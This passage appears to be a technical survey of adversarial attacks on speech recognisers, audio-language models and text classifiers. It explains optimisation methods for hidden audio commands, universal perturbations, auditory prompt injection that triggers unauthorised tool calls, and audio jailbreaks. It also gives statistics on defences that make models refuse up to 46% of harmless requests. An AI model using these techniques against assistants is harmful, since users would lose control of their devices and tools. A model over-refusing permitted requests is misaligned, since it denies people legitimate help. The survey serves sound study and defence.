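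Qin and colleagues found this penalty hard to minimise when starting from a large perturbation, so they worked in two stages. They first found a small perturbation under an L∞ bound, as Carlini and Wagner had done. Then they dropped the bound and relied on the penalty alone to limit the noise, which could now be strong wherever the speech covered it. They raised the penalty's weight, α, while the attack worked and lowered it when the attack failed. On Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser, all 1,000 attacks produced the chosen sentence.

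The listening study recruited 80 people online and excluded three. When listeners heard one recording at a time, 23% said the masked version contained noise, compared with 19% for clean recordings and 66% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A person who hears only the masked version would therefore have little reason to be suspicious. The masked version did worse in direct comparisons. Listeners said the original sounded more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They judged the original and masked versions identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file.

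### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

During playback, the loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies weakly, the room adds echoes, and the microphone adds noise. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response, the sound a microphone picks up after a single sharp click. Combining a recording with this response through convolution adds a delayed, weaker copy of the recording for each echo.

Even one echo can disturb a carefully tuned perturbation. If an echo arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound at half its amplitude, it raises the combined amplitude by half at 200 Hz, where the two waves line up, and lowers it by half at 150 Hz, where they are exactly out of step. Changing the room or moving the microphone changes which frequencies the echo strengthens or weakens.

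Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs in *CommanderSong*, an early attack that worked through the air. They recorded the sequence that Kaldi's neural network produced for a spoken command, then altered a song until the network produced a matching sequence. To prepare the song for playback, they added a general model of loudspeaker and background noise to the optimisation. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the songs were supplied as files and 96% when they were played through the air, and none of more than 200 online listeners identified a command. However, Schönherr and colleagues describe the playback as very limited, because the attacker had to adjust the settings to the particular loudspeaker and recording device.

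Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, aimed for a perturbation that would work in many rooms. They took expectation over transformations from printed images and replaced the changes in angle and lighting with changes in acoustics:

minimise E[ CTC(x′, t) ] + c · ‖δ‖, where x′ = h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w

B is a filter that keeps only the perturbation's frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that ordinary equipment reproduces. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, h is an impulse response drawn from a collection of 615, and w is random noise. E is the average over h and w, which keeps the perturbation from depending on the details of one room.

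They tested the method on DeepSpeech with two four-second music clips and three phrases of two or three words. For each of the six combinations, they found a perturbation that worked on all ten plays, both from a loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone and over an FM radio in the same room. Testing one combination took more than 18 hours, because they had to play 500 intermediate versions ten times each.

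These perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, so the noise had between 21% and 98% of the music's average amplitude. No participant in the listening experiment heard the target phrase, but at that noise level listeners could probably tell that something was wrong with the music.

Qin and colleagues tried to combine robustness with masking. They simulated 1,000 random rooms for optimisation and another 100 for testing, varying the room's size, the positions of speaker and microphone, and the length of the echoes. Neither their masked attack nor Carlini and Wagner's worked in any test room. Perturbations optimised over the simulated rooms succeeded 63% of the time. For 81% of these, Qin and colleagues could then add the masking penalty and keep the attack working, with a success rate of about 50%.

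Every listener heard noise in the robust versions, and 83% heard it even after masking, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same test. A perturbation that works in many rooms has to be stronger, and the speech can't cover all of it. Echoes themselves probably didn't make the noise audible. As Qin and colleagues explain, a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the noise by about the same amount at each frequency, so noise hidden before playback should stay roughly hidden afterwards. They didn't play these recordings through a real loudspeaker.

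Printed images have the same problem. Citing 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Qin and colleagues write that physical attacks on images need more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones. If that is a ratio of amplitudes, it is more than 24 dB. Qin and colleagues add that nobody had yet made a completely imperceptible physical attack on images.

Attackers in both fields have therefore looked for changes that people notice but ignore. Schönherr and colleagues mention stickers on traffic signs, which are visible but look harmless. Listeners may similarly ignore poor sound quality in a song. Yakura and Sakuma point out that sound gives the attacker a practical advantage, because one broadcast can reach every phone in a building, while a printed image has to be in front of a particular camera.

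Attacks have since worked at greater playback distances. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites work by Chen and Sakuma in which attacks succeeded at up to 6 metres, even without a line of sight between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

### Playback against an audio-language model

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model (a language model that takes sound as input through an audio encoder). They wanted the model to output a wake phrase, alone or followed by a command such as deleting calendar events. With white-box access, they optimised the probability of each token in the target text, as in attacks on encoder-decoder recognisers.

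Sadasivan and colleagues used noise as the whole input, with no speech or music under it. They limited its amplitude to either 1% or 10% of full scale and its length to two or four seconds. When given to the model as a file, the noise produced the exact target text every time, for all three targets and every combination of length and loudness. But only other sounds in the room could mask it from listeners. The researchers call the noise stealthy but report no listening test.

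For playback, they applied three random distortions during the optimisation:

- shifting the sound in time, with the part that ran off the end moved to the start
- adding random noise
- deleting random frequency bands from the spectrogram and converting the result back to sound, a technique called SpecAugment

A Chromebook played the four-second noise, an iPhone 15 recorded it, and the recording was given to Qwen2-Audio. The attack never worked when the noise had been optimised without distortions, with time shifts alone, or with time shifts and added noise. Time shifts with SpecAugment gave a success rate of 70%, and time shifts, added noise and SpecAugment together gave 100%. SpecAugment's deletion of frequency bands probably helped because it stopped the attack from depending on any band that the loudspeaker or the phone might weaken. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no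 difference to the wake phrase.

These percentages come from ten outputs with different random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would vary between rooms. The paper doesn't give the distance between the devices. The experiment also covered only the model's text output, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password before sending money.

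They then tested whether simple processing would stop the wake-phrase attack. The table compares the original file with the version recorded on the phone.

| Processing before the model | Original file | Recorded version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25%, 50% or 75% | 100% | 100% |
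| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression at 24 kbit/s | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression at 1.5 to 12 kbit/s | 0% | 0% |

The recorded version worked perfectly on its own, but changing its sample rate by 20% stopped it, although the original file survived the same change. Playback had probably left the attack little margin for further distortion. Testing these defences only on digital files would therefore make them look weaker than they are against attacks played through a loudspeaker.

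Sadasivan and colleagues also made an untargeted noise to play while a person is talking. The noise pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech. At 10% of full scale, it raised the model's word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. The error rate was measured against the model's own transcripts of the clean recordings. In a playback test with 25 speech recordings, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about its output, averaged about 14 with the adversarial noise and 3 with random noise.

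### Putting the noise where a codec keeps it

EnCodec, the most effective defence in these tests, is a codec, meaning a program that compresses and reconstructs sound. Most codecs are especially damaging to masked noise because they save space by discarding what people can't hear. Schönherr and colleagues had found that MP3 compression distorted the hidden sentence in their own attack but didn't restore the original one. Codecs are also hard to avoid, because messaging apps, internet calls and streaming services all compress audio.

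Sadasivan and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about such a defence could optimise against it. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, did this for ordinary codecs, with EnCodec as their tool. EnCodec is a neural network whose encoder turns sound into a series of vectors, known as its latent representation, and whose decoder turns the vectors back into sound. The attack changes the vectors instead of the audio samples:

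1. Encode a speech or music recording into vectors z.
2. Add a perturbation δ to the vectors, keeping every entry within a bound, and decode z + δ into sound.
3. Compress the sound with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at a randomly chosen bitrate between 16 and 128 kbit/s.
4. Give the result to the audio-language model and compute the cross-entropy of the target text.
5. Follow the gradient back to δ, treating Opus as if it had changed nothing, because its rounding steps have no useful gradient.

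The first 300 of 1,000 steps don't use Opus compression, and the rest alternate between compressed and uncompressed audio. Random bitrates serve the same purpose as the random rooms that Yakura and Sakuma used.

For comparison, Roh and colleagues trained an attack on the audio samples in the same way, with the same Opus simulation and about the same signal-to-noise ratio. On Qwen2-Audio, with spoken banking requests as the recordings, the success rates were:

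| Compression | Latent attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbit/s | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 64 kbit/s | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbit/s | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 kbit/s | 2% | 0% |

The optimisation never used MP3 or AAC. The AAC result depended on the model and the recording. With the same kind of speech, the newer Qwen2.5-Omni produced the target 66% of the time after AAC compression at this bitrate. On Qwen2-Audio, music worked better than speech.

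Roh and colleagues attribute the advantage to frequency. The latent attack put 88.4% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where codecs use most of their data, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. Within any one range of frequencies, Opus preserved the two perturbations equally well. EnCodec's decoder produces very little sound above 4,000 Hz from changes to its vectors, even random ones.

They conclude that robustness comes from where the attacker makes the change, not how it is optimised. Their results only partly support this. When they left Opus out of the optimisation in a test with music, the latent attack's success rate at 32 kbit/s and below fell to 0%, compared with up to 60% for the full method. They also didn't test a waveform attack with a filter like Yakura and Sakuma's, which would show whether low frequencies alone explain the gap.

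The noise is again clearly audible. The next table uses the banking recordings to show how speech quality and attack success change as the bound on δ grows. Quality is averaged over three models, and success is measured on Qwen2-Audio. PESQ automatically estimates how people would rate speech quality, on a scale from about 1 to 4.6.

| Bound on δ | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ | Success, Opus 64 kbit/s | Success, Opus 128 kbit/s |
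|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 dB | 2.63 | 48% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 6.1 dB | 1.69 | 80% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 3.7 dB | 1.33 | 92% | 92% |

All three settings fall well short of the 30 to 40 dB that Olivier and Raj estimated is needed for noise to go unnoticed. The words remain understandable. At the middle setting, they score about 0.90 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility. Roh and colleagues say that altered music wouldn't sound obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but they didn't test this with listeners.

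They accept the loss of quality as unavoidable because, in their view, a perturbation with a PESQ score near 4 would have to occupy frequencies that the codec removes. Codecs don't remove every inaudible detail, especially at high bitrates, so quieter attacks may still be possible. Roh and colleagues didn't use a loudspeaker. They tested Opus, MP3 and AAC, but not a full pass through EnCodec, the defence that had stopped nearly all of Sadasivan and colleagues' attacks.

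## One sound for many recordings: Whisper and audio-language models

Most of the attacks described so far compute noise for one recording, so the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for each new recording. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one sound and adds it to whatever people say later.

### One perturbation, averaged over many recordings

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal image perturbation from a set of photographs. For speech, the attacker uses a set of N recordings x₁ to x_N and looks for a single δ:

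minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ), t ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the recogniser, t is the target phrase and ℓ is the loss for that phrase. An attacker who only wants errors maximises the loss for each recording's correct transcript instead. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of recordings, averages their gradients, updates δ and clips it to the bound. The attacker then tests whether δ also works on recordings outside the set.

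Averaging the loss over recordings limits the perturbation to changes that help across many voices and sentences. Suppose raising one sample of δ would lower the loss by 3 on one recording but raise it by 2 and 1 on two others. The average change is zero, so the optimiser leaves that sample unchanged, although an attack on the first recording alone would have raised it.

Recordings can last a second or several minutes, so the attacker has to cut, pad or repeat a universal δ to match each one. Images don't have this problem because a classifier resizes every picture to the same dimensions. Timing is also uncertain, because someone may start speaking half a second before or after the noise begins. The attacker can handle this with expectation over transformations, averaging the loss over random shifts of δ as well as over recordings.

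The attacker can also place a short clip before or after the speech instead of on top of it. The nearest equivalent for images is a sticker, though a sticker covers part of the picture and the clip leaves every word intact.

Neekhara and colleagues applied the image method to an untargeted attack on DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019). They went through a set of recordings and adjusted δ whenever DeepSpeech still transcribed one well. They counted the attack as successful on a recording when the character error rate exceeded 50%, and reported a success rate of about 89%.

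*Muting Whisper* (2024), by Raina and colleagues, placed the sound in front of the speech. If Whisper's decoder produces its end token first, the transcript is empty, so the attacker needs to control only one decoding step:

minimise −(1/N) Σᵢ log P( end token | [δ, xᵢ] )

where [δ, xᵢ] is the clip followed by the recording. A clip of 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, silenced the Whisper model it was built for on more than 97% of speech samples. Carlini and Wagner had also found silence the easiest target on DeepSpeech. Later researchers developed clips that change the model's behaviour or work only under chosen conditions, according to the survey by Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*.

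### Attacks that need only the encoder

The encoder in an audio-language model often comes from Whisper, and its output goes to the language model along with any text. An end-to-end attack computes gradients through both the language model and the encoder to make a chosen reply more likely. An encoder-only attack tries to make the encoder's output for one recording resemble its output for a different sound, without optimizing for a particular reply.

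Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, combined the second approach with a universal perturbation. They had a speech synthesiser say the target command, passed that recording through the encoder E and stored the resulting vectors H. They then optimised

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ (1/L) Σₜ [ 1 − cos( E(xᵢ + δ)ₜ, Hₜ ) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.02

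The inner sum covers the encoder's L time steps. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the loss reaches zero when every vector points in the same direction as its counterpart in the spoken command. The language model would then receive roughly the same input as if someone had said the command.

The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but not the language model's. This matters because developers often combine a public encoder with a private language model. Lapid and Sipper had made the same assumption in a 2023 attack on models that turn images into text.

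Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, which uses the encoder from Whisper large-v3. They trained one perturbation for each command on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets. The table gives the share of recordings that the model transcribed as the target command.

| Target | Banking queries in three English accents | Harder audiobook speech | One-second keywords | Mean |
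|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Command to unlock a door | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Threat to delete data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same bound never produced a target. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the wake phrase did badly on the keywords because a one-second recording leaves little room for the perturbation. But the threat to delete data did better on the keywords than on the longer recordings, so duration can't be the whole explanation.

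Leaving out the language model also saves time and memory. A thousand optimisation steps took 2 minutes 2 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 28 seconds for an end-to-end attack, and used half as much memory. At those speeds, the 30,000 steps used for each perturbation would take about one hour instead of nearly four. The paper gives no success rate for the end-to-end attack, so this comparison doesn't show which attack works better.

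An attack counted as a success if the model transcribed the command, which is weaker evidence than if the model had obeyed it. Ziv and colleagues conclude that safety training in the language model can't protect against an attack on the encoder, but they didn't test whether the model would refuse a harmful request delivered this way. They describe the noise as imperceptible based on spectrograms, without a listening test. A bound of 2% of full scale is 34 dB below the loudest possible sample, but in a recording that peaks at 20% of full scale, the noise could peak only 20 dB below the speech. They also tested only one model and didn't play the sound through a loudspeaker.

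### Auditory prompt injection

A user may ask an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a song in a recording that came from someone else. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in the recording, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask.

This reverses the usual universal attack. The recording is fixed, and the perturbation has to work with many different instructions. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, the attack is end-to-end and minimises a sum of three terms:

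E over instructions c [ ℓ( M(x̂, c), r ) ] + α · ‖x̂ − x ∗ h‖₂ + β · max( κ − W, 0 )

M is the model, x̂ is the altered recording and r is the reply the attacker wants. The first term averages the loss for that reply over 100 sample instructions. The reply can contain a tool call, such as a web search, which the assistant's software then carries out.

The second term is meant to hide the change. Chen, Wang and colleagues convolve each 0.2-second piece of the recording with a short filter that they optimise, instead of adding noise. The filters start from h, a real room's impulse response, and the penalty keeps the result close to the original with that room's echo. A listener should therefore hear slight reverberation instead of hiss.

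The third term penalizes low attention to the recording. Attention here means the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. W is the average share of attention that the reply's tokens give to the recording, and the penalty applies when W is below κ, set at 1.5%. Chen, Wang and colleagues added the term after noticing that, in failed attacks, attention shifted from the recording to the user's instruction.

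On the small model Voxtral-Mini, perturbations trained on a single pair of instructions caused the intended behaviour with unseen instructions in only 18% to 65% of trials, depending on the behaviour. Most of the improvement came from training on many instructions, which raised every rate above 77%. The attention term added another 1 to 14 percentage points.

The main experiment covered 13 open models and 10 target replies, which ranged from claiming to hear nothing to giving false information. For each combination, Chen, Wang and colleagues altered a 15-second recording and tested it with 100 unseen instructions. The average success rate for each type of behaviour was between 84% and 94%. On three models that can use tools, attacks that triggered unauthorised tool calls had average success rates between 79% and 96%. The lowest individual result, 59%, was for a two-step attack on Voxtral-Mini,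 which often asked the user for confirmation before sending an email.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker controls a larger share of the recording. When the attacker perturbed only 15 seconds, the success rate on one small model fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Perturbing 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

For speech, the altered recordings had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 dB, compared with 22.2 dB for the better of two additive attacks. But the 29.3 dB figure was measured against the original recordings with the echo already added, so it doesn't count the echo as noise. Someone who knew the original recording might notice the echo. The attacker also needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, although some sounds built on open models worked on commercial voice agents.

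### When a model turns sound into tokens

Nine of the 13 models pass the encoder's vectors to the language model as continuous numbers, so the gradient can flow back to the waveform. Three convert the sound into discrete audio tokens, and one uses both methods. Discrete tokens let the language model treat sound like text, but they also present an attacker with the same obstacle as text.

The conversion is called vector quantisation. The model stores a codebook of K vectors c₁ to c_K, and replaces each encoder vector eₜ with the number of the nearest one:

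zₜ = the k that minimises ‖eₜ − c_k‖

The language model then looks up an embedding for that number, as it would for a word. If a codebook has only two entries, at 0 and 1, moving the encoder output from 0.30 to 0.35 doesn't change the token, because 0 is still the nearest entry. The token changes only when the output passes 0.5, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

A common solution is to pretend during the backward pass that the rounding did nothing, as Roh and colleagues did with Opus compression. That doesn't work directly here because the encoder's vectors and the language model's embeddings have different lengths. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead give every codebook entry a weight that depends on its distance:

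w_k = exp( (−‖eₜ − c_k‖ + g_k) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( (−‖eₜ − cⱼ‖ + gⱼ) / τ )

Here g_k is random noise and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. (The paper's printed formula takes the logarithm of the negative distance, which is undefined. The version above matches the paper's description of the distances as logits.) The weights change smoothly even while the token stays the same. In the example, with no noise and τ = 1, raising the output from 0.30 to 0.35 lowers the weight of the entry at 0 from 0.599 to 0.574.

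The attack uses the single nearest token in the forward pass and the smooth weights to compute the gradient. On two of the models with discrete tokens, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, it worked about as well as on models without them. On the third, SpeechGPT, the average success rate was only 15% to 42%. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 for each of the other two. With a coarser codebook, more small changes would have no effect, but the three models also differ in other ways, so the explanation is untested.

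Discrete tokens therefore make optimisation harder, but audio still differs from text. The attacker edits a continuous waveform and can push many encoder vectors across a boundary with changes that listeners may not notice, whereas a text attacker has to replace visible words. Feng and colleagues describe an attack closer to the text methods, which searches directly for a sequence of audio tokens and then synthesises sound from it.

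### Jailbreaks by wording, voice and signal

A jailbreak makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Someone can jailbreak an audio-language model without adversarial noise by reading aloud a prompt that works on text models. Benchmarks help show how much an attack on the audio signal adds beyond the spoken prompt.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight attacks on 12 audio-language models. Four of the attacks turn text jailbreaks into speech, and four come from research on audio. One of the audio attacks, AdvWave, had a success rate of 96.2% in a version that rewrites the spoken words. A version that optimises the signal with gradients reached 81.2% on the three models it was tested on. The attacks were also allowed different numbers of tries, so these rates don't establish whether changing the words or changing the signal works better.

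Feng and colleagues tested five simpler attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests read by a speech synthesiser and no access to the models' parameters. Three attacks changed the wording by adding an explicit jailbreak prompt, putting the request inside a fictional story, or surrounding it with harmless material. For the other two, the researchers made 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked. One varied the voice, including its accent, emotion and speed, and sometimes the language. The other applied ordinary signal processing, such as echo, pitch changes and compression.

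They also tested two defences. VoiceShield is a classifier that screens audio before it reaches the model, and the defensive prompt is a written warning to the model. The table gives average success rates, and its last row gives the share of harmless requests refused.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
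| Fictional story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Surrounding harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Voice, best of 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal processing, best of 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The fictional story worked more often in one try than signal processing did in 20. Changing the voice had the highest success rate, but it had 20 tries. It took 74.8 seconds per request, including the time to synthesise and judge every version, compared with 11.9 seconds for the story. None of these attacks optimised a waveform against the model, so the signal-processing row provides little evidence about adversarial perturbations.

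Both defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. VoiceShield recognised explicit jailbreak prompts well but did little against changes of voice, and it raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 percentage points. The defensive prompt lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. These refusals were a bigger drawback than computing time. VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds per request, and the defensive prompt made responses faster because they were shorter.

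Peng and colleagues tested five defences, which act on either the prompt or the model's response. Filtering the response helps against attacks on the audio signal because the filter can detect harmful text without having to recognise the sound that caused it. It is less useful against prompt injection, where the reply may look harmless.

### Detecting an optimised sound

Chen, Wang and colleagues found this problem when they asked Voxtral-Mini to check its own replies against the user's instruction. The check caught 28% of injected replies and wrongly flagged 4% of normal ones. It almost never caught replies in which the model refused an ordinary request or claimed that it couldn't hear the recording. Putting examples of injection in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most behaviours.

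They then tried to detect the altered sound by distorting it and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Resampling, filtering and two other distortions scored below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Masking some of the audio tokens worked better, scoring between 0.71 and 0.85.

The best detector was a simple classifier that compared the attention given to the recording, which the attack was designed to increase, with the attention given to the user's instruction. It detected 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged had been altered.

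Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, lowering the attention threshold κ from 1.5% to 1% to make the perturbation less conspicuous. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of the inputs it flagged were attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. An attacker who penalised detection directly might do better, because this attack only weakened an existing term in the loss.

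### Where one audio jailbreak acts

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a defender could filter out the frequencies that an attack called AdvWave-P depends on. AdvWave-P adds a perturbation bounded at 1% of full scale. On Qwen2-Audio, it succeeded on 76.7% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 0.8% for the same requests without the perturbation. A language model judged the replies, and comparing its judgments with one author's suggests that the attack's true success rate may be about 87%.

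They divided the spectrum into eight bands and removed one band at a time from the perturbation, leaving the speech unchanged. The more of the perturbation's energy a band held, the more its removal tended to reduce the attack's success, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Removing the highest band cut the success rate to 5.4%, but this may reflect how much energy that band held rather than a dependence on high frequencies.

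Chen, Kim and colleagues then redrew the bands to hold equal energy. Removing any one of them reduced success to between 7% and 16%. The perturbation apparently works as a whole, and removing any large block makes the attack much less successful. Removing the same amount of energy in scattered pieces reduced success less, especially at low frequencies. With 16 bands of equal energy, removing a narrow band between 7,520 and 7,960 Hz caused the largest drop, but they ran no random comparison at that resolution, so it is unclear whether the band's position mattered.

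A filter that defeats an existing perturbation may not stop an attacker who accounts for the filter when optimising a new one. In a small test with 20 requests, perturbations restricted to one or two chosen bands succeeded at most 40% of the time, while those restricted to a random half of the spectrogram's cells averaged an 86% success rate. A real filter would also remove part of the speech, which this test left intact.

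In their audit, Chen, Kim and colleagues also looked for the layers of the language model where the attack takes effect. For each band, they measured how far removing it moved the model's internal vectors for the audio, and whether the jailbreak then failed. After they adjusted for the band's energy, larger movements were associated with more failures at every layer. The coefficient rose from 0.63 where the audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32.

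This correlation doesn't show that the late layers cause the jailbreak. To test for a cause, the researchers copied internal vectors from a successful attack into a run where removing a band had stopped it. This restored the jailbreak 83% of the time at the entrance, but never from layer 18 to layer 30. By then, the positions that produce the reply had already used the damaged audio, so the copying may have come too late to have an effect. The test also used only 12 requests. Results from a second model, LLaMA-Omni, were inconclusive because it already complied with 41% of the harmful requests without any perturbation.

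## Changing words to fool text classifiers

Words have no equivalent of the smallest possible change to a pixel's value, and changing just one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. The number of changed words, the closest text equivalent of the L0 norm, is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack is fair.

An attacker needs a way to choose the words and a way to test whether the altered text still means the same thing. Researchers have made much more progress on choosing words than on testing meaning.

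### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to predict what a swap would do to the loss without running the classifier on the new text. Write L(e) for the loss when one position in the text has the embedding e and everything else stays the same. If token a is there now, a first-order approximation gives the loss for token b:

L(e_b) ≈ L(e_a) + (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

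The estimated change is therefore (e_b − e_a) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient at the current embedding. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every position, and each possible swap then requires only a subtraction and a dot product. Testing every swap directly would take about 600,000 forward passes for a 20-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 words.

Suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings labels a review positive, and the attacker wants to replace the word "fine". Its vector is (0.4, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss there is (1, −2). The last column of the table assumes that the loss curves downwards, so the true change in loss is the estimate minus 1.5 times the squared distance between the vectors of "fine" and its replacement.

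| Candidate | Vector | Difference from "fine" | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "decent" | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.4 | +0.325 |
| "nice" | (0.3, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 | −0.575 |
| "passable" | (1.6, −0.3) | (1.2, −0.5) | 1.2 + 1.0 = +2.2 | −0.335 |

The estimate is close for "decent" and "nice", which are near "fine". It ranks "passable" first by a wide margin, but that swap would lower the loss and make the classifier more confident in the correct label. The gradient describes the loss only around "fine", and "passable" is about six times as far away as the other two words. An image attacker avoids this error by taking smaller steps, which a text attacker can't do.

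Ebrahimi and colleagues limited the error in the estimate by recomputing the gradient after each swap, and used beam search to find swaps that work well together. Later attacks on chat assistants use the same estimate to shortlist tokens for a string added to the prompt.

"HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification" mostly tests attacks that replace one letter with another. The target was a classifier that reads characters and sorts articles from the standard AG News collection into four topics. Changing at most 10% of the characters fooled it on more than 90% of articles, even when only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence were counted. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. People can correct a typing error from context, but the classifier builds each word's vector from its letters, and one wrong letter can move that vector close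 to that of an unrelated word.

Swapping whole words was much harder. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

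### Greedy synonym replacement

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs no gradients. The attacker sends text to the classifier and sees its confidence in each category. The attack runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. If deleting "dull" lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.35. If a deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's score.
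2. Rank the words by importance and drop function words such as "the".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 candidates whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The embeddings come from a set that its makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or make the whole sentence too dissimilar, as measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector.
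5. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next word.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets. One target was BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. On single sentences from film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. On SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The average number of queries ranged from 60 for SNLI to 4,403 for long news articles.

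Much of the attack's success came from the ranking in steps 1 and 2. When Jin and colleagues instead changed the same share of words at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly.

### Combinatorial search with a guarantee

Greedy search can miss a pair of swaps that works only in combination. But with 14 alternatives for each of 20 words, there are 15²⁰, or about 3 × 10²³, possible texts, which is too many to try them all. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked when greedy search is nearly as good as trying every combination.

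Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can get for a target label by changing only the words in the set S. The function is submodular if a word adds less when the attacker has already changed others:

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y), whenever Y contains every word in X

Max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in a text, has this property. Suppose changing one word raises that response from 0 to 3, and changing another raises it from 0 to 2. The maximum after both changes is 3, so the weaker change adds 2 on its own but nothing after the stronger one. For submodular functions that never fall as S grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

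Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network with no softmax or dropout, no overlap between the windows of words it reads, and no negative weights in its last layer. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit and positive weights. The LSTM they attacked, a type of recurrent network, had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it. Even where the proof applies, the guaranteed 63% of the best gain may not be enough to change the label.

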